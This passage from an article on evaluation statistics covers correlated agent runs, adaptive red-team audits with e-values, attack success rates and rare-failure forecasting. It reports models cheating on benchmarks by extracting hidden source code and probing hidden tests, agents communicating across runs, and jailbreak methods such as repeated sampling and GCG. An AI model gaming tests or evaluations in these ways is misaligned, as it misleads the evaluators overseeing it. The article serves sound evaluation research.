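*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) attributes this measure to Kish's work on survey sampling. The effective sample size is the number of scores divided by the design effect.

Repeated runs of one task also form a group. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 20 tasks 50 times, half of all runs succeed, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 39 independent ones. The ordinary standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016, but the correct one is about 0.08. The 95% interval for the success rate is therefore roughly 34% to 66%, rather than 47% to 53%.

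Running the same tasks more often would barely help. With 500 runs of each task, the 10,000 runs would be worth about 40 independent ones, and the effective sample size could not exceed 20/0.5 = 40 however many runs were added. Running 200 tasks five times each takes no more runs than the original plan, but gives a design effect of 3 and an effective sample size of 333, which lowers the standard error to about 0.027.

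The runs in this example never communicated. Their results are correlated because the tasks differ in difficulty. One success suggests that the task is easy and that the next run will succeed too. Impossible tasks alone can produce a substantial correlation. If 35% of tasks are impossible and agents solve each of the others half the time, the correlation r is about 0.26.

This kind of correlation matters only if the evaluator wants to generalize to other tasks. For a claim about these 20 tasks alone, their difficulty is fixed and the isolated runs are independent, so the standard error is about 0.011, smaller than the ordinary formula gives. But if the runs communicate, their results depend on one another even when the claim is about a single task.

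ExploitGym's published results come from one attempt per task, but many of its tasks share a codebase. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from 161 software projects, 185 from V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The most successful model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points when calculated as if the tasks were independent.

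Whether that figure is too small depends on the claim. For a claim about flaws in V8, the 185 V8 tasks can count as separate observations if the flaws are unrelated. For a claim about browser engines in general, they are all observations of one engine. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and co-authors that supports this distinction. According to that work, the need for clustering depends on how the researchers drew their sample, and correlation within groups is not enough to establish it.

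### When there are few groups

The clustered standard error works well with many groups of questions, but small test sets may have only a few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated results with known success rates for tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. On small tests with grouped questions, neither the ordinary interval nor Miller's clustered one contained the true rate as often as stated.

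The failure is clearest when every answer has the same score. If a model passes all 20 questions in a safety test, the ordinary standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend runs from about 84% to 99.9%.

In the simulations, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group performed well on grouped questions. It estimates both the overall rate and how much the groups vary around it. With few groups, the amount of variation is uncertain, so the interval widens.

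The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian intervals, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the artificial data from the same model they used to analyse it. When they also tried data that did not match the model's starting assumptions, the Bayesian intervals lost some accuracy but generally did no worse than the standard ones.

Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from econometrics that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups. They report that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. The evaluator with 20 tasks would therefore need a wider interval than the clustered formula gives.

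Software for these corrections is freely available. Bowyer and colleagues published bayes_evals, a library for their Bayesian methods. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents another library, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups of results at random and recalculating the score. This accounts for the grouping, but Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling methods also fail when there is little data.

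Evaluators seldom use any of these tools. Chandrahas says the dominant practice is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Didenko and colleagues are more careful in their benchmark of cultural values, which uses the scenario rather than the individual answer as the unit of analysis.

The correction requires the score on every question, which outsiders often don't have. When Chandrahas reanalysed the published results of nine models on the exam benchmark MMLU, only overall accuracies were available, so the analysis had to treat all 14,042 questions as independent. Even under that assumption, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant.

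### Why no formula rescues runs that all communicate

All these methods estimate how much results vary by comparing separate groups. If every run can communicate with every other, there is only one group and nothing to compare it with.

With a single group, Miller's formula gives a standard error of practically zero. The sum then covers every pair of questions in the test. Adding the products for these pairs to the squared deviations in the ordinary standard error gives the square of the sum of all deviations from the mean, which is zero because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The formula therefore indicates almost perfect precision when the evaluator has the least information.

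The design effect gives a more sensible answer if the evaluator has a value for r. With r = 0.5, a single group of 1,000 runs provides about as much information as two independent runs. But an evaluator can't estimate r from one group, because the estimate depends on how much groups differ. A Bayesian model would still produce an interval, but its width would depend largely on the analyst's assumptions about those differences.

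A correct interval would not remove the bias either. In the example of the 2% task, an evaluator could repeat the whole experiment with hundreds of separate groups of 50 agents and get a precise estimate of 64%, but an agent working alone would still succeed only 2% of the time.

In OpenAI's evaluation, a small fraction of the agents are known to have communicated. The other agents' results remain useful, apart from the selection problem described earlier, but only if the evaluator can establish that those agents worked alone.

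### Checking for interference

An evaluator can start by listing everything that one run can change and another can read or use up, including files, stored data, accounts, network services and memory. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment. Separate environments are not enough, since the agents in OpenAI's evaluation had them. The evaluator can also place a unique random string in one run's files and search every other run's records for it. Finding the string there proves that information passed between runs, but its absence is only weak evidence that none did.

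Runs can affect one another without exchanging any information, for example by competing for memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same model scored six points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with no limits on computing resources than with the strictest limits. Removing the limits also cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. When every run has the same limits, adding runs does not average out the effect of those limits. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than three points with scepticism unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

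The order and timing of runs provide another check. If isolated runs of one task take place under constant conditions, every order of successes and failures is equally likely. The evaluator can therefore shuffle the outcomes and see how unusual the real order is, much as Oren and colleagues shuffled benchmark questions. For example, if 10 of 50 runs succeed, a random shuffle would place all 10 among the last 15 to start only about once in 3.4 million tries.

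Such a pattern would not prove that the runs communicated. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it has not formally measured the effect. It suggests running tests at several times and on several days. Randomising the task order also helps, because a slow hour then does not affect just one kind of task.

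Both kinds of timing effect may have occurred in OpenAI's evaluation. METR reports that many more agents joined the exchange as new sets of agents started on 10 and 11 July, so the information available to an agent could depend on when it started. A large share of the runs then ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. A shared cut-off like this can correlate the outcomes of runs that never communicated.

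An evaluator can distinguish communication between agents from changing conditions by dividing a task's runs into small batches that share nothing with one another and running them under the same conditions. If agents share solutions within a batch, the runs in that batch will tend to succeed or fail together. On the 2% task, five isolated agents would all succeed about three times in a billion, while five agents that shared any solution would all succeed about 10% of the time.

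Tasks known to be impossible can also serve as controls, because the true success rate is zero. However, a recorded success on such a task may have another cause, such as a flaw the evaluator did not intend. In the published ExploitGym results, Claude Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets but used the intended flaw in only 157 cases. METR also concluded that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat, so these tasks may encourage the behaviour the evaluator is trying to prevent.

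The most direct check is to repeat some runs one at a time, with the same resources and no access to anything another run produced. The evaluator should choose these runs at random. Repeating only the successful ones would lower the score even without interference, because some of them succeeded by luck.

If sharing is widespread, a handful of reruns may be enough to detect it. On the 2% task, if the recorded average of 64% were the true success rate for isolated agents, five of them would fail in a row only about 0.6% of the time. Smaller effects require far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that communication had raised a task's success rate from 10% to 15%, an evaluator would need about 690 isolated runs and about 690 independent runs in which agents could communicate. Because runs in the same group are not independent, an evaluator who counts one run from each group would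 need about 690 groups.

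## Choosing the next question after seeing the last answer

The 690 runs in that calculation are enough only if the evaluator fixes the number in advance and counts every run. Red-teamers seldom do this. If a chatbot refuses a question about explosives but carelessly answers one about medicines, a tester will ask more about medicines and stop once the weakness is clear or the money runs out. This is sensible when an expert has to read every answer. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often collect only 10 to 50 test cases and decide along the way which to add and when to stop. But the choice of probes then depends on the system's outputs, so the condition of accounted-for selection holds only if the analysis allows for that dependence, which ordinary averages and p-values do not.

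### What it does to an average

Stopping at the first failure makes a system look worse than it is, on average. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the questions about a topic, and a tester asks questions until the first failure, then reports a failure rate of one divided by the number of questions asked. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the average reported rate as p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p). If the true rate is 10%, the average reported rate is about 26%.

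Concentrating on topics that have already produced failures makes the recorded failure rate for each topic too low on average. Suppose the tester asks one question about a topic and asks another only if the system fails the first. With a true failure rate of 20%, the tester records 0% in 80% of cases, 50% in 16% and 100% in 4%, which averages 12%. The average is too low because the tester drops a topic after an initial success, without asking further questions that might reveal failures.

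Singling out the worst topic afterwards raises the measured failure rate again. If a tester asks ten questions on each of 20 topics, and the system fails 10% of the time on every topic, the topic with the worst results will have a measured failure rate of about 30% on average.

For any one topic picked in advance, Shin and colleagues give an exact expression for the error, however the tester chooses questions and decides to stop:

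average recorded rate − true rate = −Cov(recorded rate, N) / E(N)

N is the number of questions the tester ends up asking about the topic. In the 20% example, the covariance is 0.096 and E(N) is 1.2, so the error is −0.08. The expression resembles Meng's identity, but here the error comes from a correlation between the result and the amount of data behind it.

Shin and colleagues criticise earlier work for suggesting that data collected in this way always understate the average. When a tester steers the questioning, decides when to stop and singles out topics, the combined error can go in either direction. The "bandit" in their title refers to a bandit problem, in which somebody repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the approximate size of the error for several standard bandit algorithms, provided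 the algorithm is stable. There is no such formula for a human red-teamer, because the hunches that guide the testing have not been written down.

Developers face the same problem when they try many prompts on a benchmark and publish the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the gap between that score and performance on new questions the winner's curse. After the search, they fix the shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In experiments with eleven downloadable models, this correction could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one. More simply, a red team that has found the worst of 20 topics can ask new, randomly drawn questions on that topic and estimate the failure rate from those answers alone.

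### Repeated looks at the data

Deciding when to stop based on the results so far also distorts p-values. Suppose a tester wants to show that a system fails on more than 10% of medical questions, computes a p-value after each batch of answers, and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, a single planned test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, and each additional test adds another chance of one.

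Medical statisticians have calculated how much repeated looks at the data raise the false-alarm rate. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall rate for equally spaced looks at a trial of two equally good treatments as 14% for five looks, 25% for 20, 37% for 100 and 53% for 1,000. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* has the same figures for five, 20 and 100 looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, puts the rate for five looks at nearly 19%, but the older cancer-trial paper gives that figure for ten looks. In simulations for *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which concerns experiments on websites, every stopping policy tried had more than doubled the intended error rate by 10,000 observations.

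People who look at their results before deciding what to test next may be acting in good faith. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher, who later disavowed her well-known finding, recalled that testing subjects in small batches and checking along the way had "seemed like saving money". Since statisticians have objected to the practice since the 1940s with little effect, Ramdas and colleagues recommend methods that remain valid however often people check the results.

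### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues apply such methods to AI audits. They test whether the system has a failure mode rather than estimating an average. A failure mode is a group of inputs that is large enough to matter and on which the system does too badly.

Let V(S) be the share of inputs in a group S that the system answers correctly, q the lowest acceptable share, and ε the smallest group that counts, as a fraction of all inputs. The audit tests two hypotheses:

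- *The model's hypothesis:* every group that makes up at least ε of the inputs has V(S) ≥ q.
- *The auditor's hypothesis:* by question m at the latest, the auditor's search will settle on groups with V(S) < q and stay on them.

Suppose a customer-service chatbot gets 6% of its questions in Portuguese and answers only 70% of those correctly. With q at 90% and ε at 5%, the hypothesis about the model is false. The hypothesis about the auditor is true if the auditor finds the Portuguese questions, or another weak group, and keeps testing that group.

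The hypotheses can't both be true, because a search can't settle on a failing group if none exists. Both are false if the system has a failure mode that this auditor won't find.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor bets against it in a game described by Ramdas and colleagues. The auditor starts with one unit of money and stakes everything on each answer. Before seeing an answer, the auditor chooses the factor by which each possible outcome will multiply the stake. The only rule is that the average factor must not exceed 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the auditor can't expect to gain, whichever questions they pick and whenever they stop. The auditor's running wealth is an e-process, a measure of evidence whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping point.

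The auditor rejects the hypothesis once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, that means a wealth of 20. To see why, suppose a bettor stops on reaching 20, and let P be the probability of ever reaching it. The bettor's expected wealth on stopping is then at least 20 × P. If the hypothesis is true, this expected wealth can't exceed 1, so P is at most 1/20. This bound, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole audit, so the auditor can check the wealth after every answer without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

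Zhou and colleagues' simplest bet is a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of the observed answer at a success rate of q − δ by its probability at a success rate of q, where δ is a separation that the auditor fixes beforehand. With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the factors are:

failure: (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.9) = 3

success: 0.7 / 0.9 = 7/9

At a true success rate of 90%, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the system succeeds more often, the bettor loses money on average.

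Three failures in a row multiply the wealth to 27, and the auditor can reject the model's hypothesis. Four failures and six successes leave it at 3⁴ × (7/9)⁶, or about 18, which is below the 20 needed to reject. But the order matters, because the wealth may have passed 20 earlier, when an auditor who checks after every answer would have seen it. If the first three answers are failures, the auditor can reject then, and later successes don't undo the rejection. The wealth stays below 20 throughout only if the fourth failure comes last and at least two successes come before the third failure.

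The audit is shorter when the system does worse on the group. Estimating roughly from the average growth of the wealth, rejection takes about seven questions if the system answers 50% of the group's questions correctly, 20 at 70% and 160 at 80%. Above about 81%, the wealth tends to shrink, so this bet would usually miss a group with a success rate of 85%, even though the requirement is 90%.

Zhou and colleagues improve on the simple bet in two ways. The auditor can estimate the alternative success rate from earlier answers instead of fixing it at q − δ. The auditor can also divide the initial stake among many possible starting points, since a search may take some time to find a weak spot. Without this split, an auditor whose search begins with 12 successes has only 5% of the money left, and then needs six straight failures instead of three to reach 20.

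The test of the auditor's hypothesis reverses the bets, so successes increase the wealth. It can begin only at question m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because a search that has found nothing may still find something on its next question. Each success multiplies the wealth by at most 1/q, so with q = 0.9 the auditor needs at least 29 successes in a row from question m onwards. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests, since at most one of the hypotheses can be true.

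### Experiments with simulated and real failures

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system's results on the 448 science questions of GPQA. They gave each combination of subject and level its own probability of a correct answer, so they knew where the failures were. The threshold q was 85% and ε was 5%. Biology and physics always met the threshold. In chemistry, the probability of a correct answer was 25–40% for a large weakness, 50–75% for a medium one, 60–77% for a small one and 92–96% for none. They ran 100 simulated audits for each setting, with up to 250 questions per audit, m = 40 and α = 5%.

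The study compared several auditors. One sampled evenly across the known subjects and levels. Another used 30 extra answers to find where the system was weak, then followed a fixed plan. An "oracle" knew the failing group from the start. The adaptive auditor did not know the subjects or levels. After every answer, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict which questions the system would get wrong, and it mostly asked those.

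The adaptive auditor detected failure modes far more often than the two with preset plans, which often passed systems that had a weakness. It did best with both improvements to the bet. When the simulated system had no weakness, no method reported one. Zero false alarms in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, below the promised limit of 5%. But chemistry was well above the threshold in that setting, and a system with every group at exactly 85% would have been a harder test.

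According to the paper's abstract, rigorous conclusions are possible from "as few as 20 observations". That figure matches the oracle's fastest cases, which took 15 to 25 questions because the oracle started with information about where to look. The figure also applies only to finding a failure. To pass a system at a threshold of 85%, the auditor needs 19 successes in a row to reach a wealth of 20. Successes count only from question 40, so no system could have passed before question 58.

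Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had already annotated 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them in 88% of the 2,268 comparisons, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories fell below the threshold of 83%. In 40 repeated audits, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. With both improvements to the bet, it again found failures most often and with the fewest questions, apart from an auditor that had been told which categories were weak. Because this system has failure modes, the experiment could not measure false alarms. The adaptive auditor was a computer program in every experiment, and Zhou and colleagues leave audits by human testers to future work.

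### What the bets still require

The auditor may choose any group for any reason, but must choose it and fix the bet before seeing the answer. Otherwise, the auditor could make money against any system by asking about medicines, seeing a failure, and only then declaring that the bet was on medicines.

The auditor must also draw inputs from the chosen group at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Suppose a system answers 95% of chemistry questions correctly, and the auditor bets against chemistry but picks three questions that most models are known to get wrong. Three failures would make the auditor reject a true hypothesis. This requirement is hard to meet when the auditor has no real inputs and must write or generate them. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the result then applies to the generator's version of the group, and a failure mode that the audit finds may occur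 in real use at a rate below ε.

The system must stay the same throughout the audit. If the developer updates it after question 20, the final wealth combines evidence about two systems and may not accurately reflect either. The bets also don't correct for a model that behaves differently when tested, because V(S) is then the success rate on probes, not in real use.

Teams can combine their evidence as long as they count every result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that a new team may decide to continue because an earlier result looked promising, collect fresh data and multiply its wealth by the earlier team's. If one team ends with 6 and the next with 4, the combined wealth is 24 and they can reject the null hypothesis. But if a third team ended with 0.3, the total is 7.2, and leaving that team out would turn an inconclusive audit into a rejection. Auditors also can't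 start with an ordinary p-value and switch to betting when it comes out above 0.05, because the planned test has already used up the permitted chance of a false alarm.

### What passing an audit means

By itself, rejecting the auditor's hypothesis shows only that at some point from question m onwards the search chose a group that met the threshold. An auditor who asks only easy questions will get this result from almost any system. The preset auditors in the simulation did much the same when they passed systems with a weakness in chemistry.

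A pass certifies the whole system only if the search is strong enough. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit, provided the search is certain to settle eventually on a failing group if one exists. Several strategies have this property, including random sampling combined with a suitable model of where the system fails. But they don't show how large m must be in practice. Forty random questions have a 13% chance of including none from a group that makes up 5% of inputs. No search has the property if failures depend on a signal that the auditor can't construct, as in Srivastava's cryptographic example.

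An auditor could measure how well a search finds failures by planting some. For example, a colleague could make 20 copies of the system, instruct each to answer wrongly on a different group of inputs, and keep the groups secret. A pass on the original system is much better evidence if the search finds 18 of the 20 planted failures than if it finds three, at least for failures like the planted ones.

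### Dropping runs after seeing them

Even if an evaluator chooses every question properly, deciding afterwards which runs to count can violate the condition of accounted-for selection. METR faced this decision in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated in many runs. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, even though it had tried to remove opportunities by changing or dropping some easily exploited tasks when it revised its tasks in January.

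The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts one task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 20% figure is how often the model completed the task within the rules. An evaluator who wants to know how often it would succeed if cheating were impossible can say only that the rate is between 20% and 70%.

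As in the ExploitGym evaluation, discarding runs biases the results if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain why the upper limit was more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Having a standard method protects METR from suspicion of picking the figure it liked, but the method still depends on detecting the cheating. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with the leaked BrowseComp questions.

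### Logs of choices, stopping rules and exclusions

The CONSORT guide advises medical researchers to set out in the trial protocol, before the trial starts, how they will adjust for repeated looks at the data. An AI auditor who plans to use ordinary p-values should do the same before the audit starts.

An auditor who uses bets needs no stopping rule but must keep a log. Before sending each question, the auditor records the chosen group, the bet and the random draw that selected the question. An outsider can then recompute the wealth after every answer and confirm that it reached 20. Each entry needs a time stamp, because without one, a log written afterwards looks the same as one kept during the audit.

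Comparing many audits can reveal undeclared stopping rules. If auditors fix the length in advance, the last answer should be a failure about as often as any other. Suppose the overall failure rate is 10% and 30 out of 40 audits end on a failure. Then auditors have almost certainly been stopping when they found one, and their average failure rates are too high. Stopping on a failure is harmless in an audit by betting, because the rejection doesn't rely on the average.

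The log should list every run that started, including crashes and abandoned attempts, and give the reason for each exclusion. The person who decides on exclusions should not see the scores. A reader can check the list against the provider's usage records, which also count runs the auditor may have left out. The auditor can then calculate the result twice, counting all the excluded runs first as successes and then as failures. If an auditor starts 200 runs, drops 10 and finds eight failures in the rest, the failure rate is between 4% and 9%. The system would meet a 10% limit either way, but whether it meets a 5% limit depends on how the excluded runs are counted.

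## Comparing attack success rates

Outsiders can use a complete log to recompute a red team's result, but not to determine whether it is comparable to another team's. Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Readers then assume that the system with the lower rate is safer, or that the attack with the higher rate is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such comparisons are unfounded.

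The name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate usually counts requests rather than attempts. If an attacker tries one request 50 times and gets a single harmful answer, a team that counts attempts may record a success rate of 2% for that request, while a team that counts requests may record 100%.

### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors have some reason to prefer the new treatment. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be unfair, however many patients took part.

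A published attack success rate can be treated as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as a harmful answer, which population the requests come from, what the attacker may do, and how the team combines several attempts into one verdict on a request. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing, which normally means they share the same definition of harm, population of requests and counting rule. The second, "measurement validity", requires that each rate measure its probability accurately. The requests must represent the population, and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful) must not make errors that favour one side.

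### One attempt against 392

A published comparison of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Generation Exploitation, the experimenters collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the request counted as a success if a judge found that answer harmful. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the experimenters refined each request over 500 steps but collected only one answer at the end.

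An attack with a 1% chance of working on a request has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. The gap between success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the second method 392 attempts too, using the intermediate versions of each request.

They also repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero.

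These changes can leave the average success rate per attempt the same but still change the success rate over many attempts. Suppose the chance of success per attempt drops from 50% to 47% for half the requests and rises from zero to 3% for the other half. The average stays at 25%. With 49 attempts per request, at least one attempt still succeeds for almost every request in the first half, and now does for about 78% of those in the second. The share of all requests with at least one success therefore rises from 50% to about 89%.

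Repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 attack methods and gave each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times at a very random setting. They obtained at least one success on 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best method reached 88% with about 50 attempts and most were below 60%, but unmodified requests were tried only once each. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

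Attack success rates can be misleading even when papers name their counting rule, because "Top-1" has more than one meaning. Some researchers count a request as a success if any of several prompt templates works on it. Others calculate a separate rate for each template and report the highest. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first method gives a rate of 100% and the second gives 10%.

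### Why the average is not enough

The chance of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k, the measure that came up with the ExploitGym agents. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula applies to one request at a time. Using the average p for a whole set of requests overstates the success rate whenever p varies between requests and k is more than one. Further attempts add little on requests that have probably already succeeded, and the average doesn't show how many of the successes come from such requests. Since (1 − p)^k is convex in p, its average over the requests is at least as large as its value at the average p.

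The table shows three hypothetical systems with the same average success rate of 10% per attempt. In the first, every request has the same probability of success, p = 0.1. In the second, p varies smoothly across requests and is often close to zero, following a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 4.5. In the third, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 10% | Smooth spread | A tenth always succeed |
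|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 10% |

An evaluator who made one attempt per request would conclude that the three systems were equally safe. In the last system, further attempts on a request add no information, so making ten attempts per request gives a design effect of 10.

Stanford AIMS Lab summarises work by Schaeffer and co-authors on this pattern. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k, but the average of that chance over all requests often shrinks only as a power of k because many requests have a tiny p. With the smooth spread above, once k is large, making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of unbroken requests only by a factor of about three.

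The formula also requires that attempts on the same request are independent. This assumption is reasonable if each attempt starts a fresh conversation, but it fails if the attacker changes tactics after each refusal. The evaluator must then repeat the whole sequence of attempts and count how often the sequence succeeds.

Real models differ widely in how their attack success rates grow. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five downloadable models, 10,000 times each. They also recorded one answer per request with randomness switched off.

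| Model | Harmful in one answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B differed by about two requests out of 313 with one answer per request, and by nearly 150 with 10,000. Part of the increase from one column to the other may come from switching on randomness rather than from the number of attempts, but within each column all five models were tested the same way.

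### Requests that are not harmful and judges that err unequally

Two teams can use the same counting rule and still measure different things if their requests differ. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests from the earlier study, they found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Many requests asked whether a model could do something instead of telling it to do so.

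This also undermines comparisons between kinds of harm. A higher success rate for political requests than for violent ones may mean only that the political requests were milder. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests come from real use, because the rates then measure how often the system complies with each kind of request people actually make.

Judges can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Let a be the true success rate for single attempts, t the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average:

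measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Even if a judge is equally accurate on two systems, it can make their attack success rates look different when they are the same. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but it measures 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the judge counts 90% of successful attacks (t) and 30% of failed ones (f) as successes for the first system, against 76% and 16% for the second.

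Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by fixed rules, but on 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge. A judge's error rate can also depend on the attack, since some attacks produce confused answers that judges mistake for harmful ones.

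A judge is more likely to report a false success when a request is attempted more times. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, it will report at least one success in 10,000 attempts for 63% of the requests that a system always refuses. The judge in Angell and colleagues' experiment can't have been that unreliable on Olmo-3-7B's answers, or it would have reported far more than 17.9%, but this doesn't establish its error rate on the other models.

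### Projecting to millions of queries

Developers may need to know about failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts such failures from the queries that came closest to causing one.

1. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
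2. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, stands for roughly the top thousandth of all queries.
4. They fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extending the line to S = 1/n gives −(log n + b) / a as the score that one query in n exceeds.

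If p is written as 10 to the power −x, a straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies x for the worst query by the same factor. For example, if one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, x has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line shrinks x by another third, to about 2.7, for one query in 10,000, which gives a p of about 0.2%. For one in 100,000, p would be about 1.7%.

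Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect such a line, because the highest values from many different distributions behave alike. Jones and colleagues also use the line to forecast the probability of at least one bad answer among n queries, 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ), which is the formula for repeated attempts with a different p for each query.

The method was tested with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the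 time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query's success rate would exceed 50%.

The researchers also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, only somewhat better than the 54% from always making the more common choice. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

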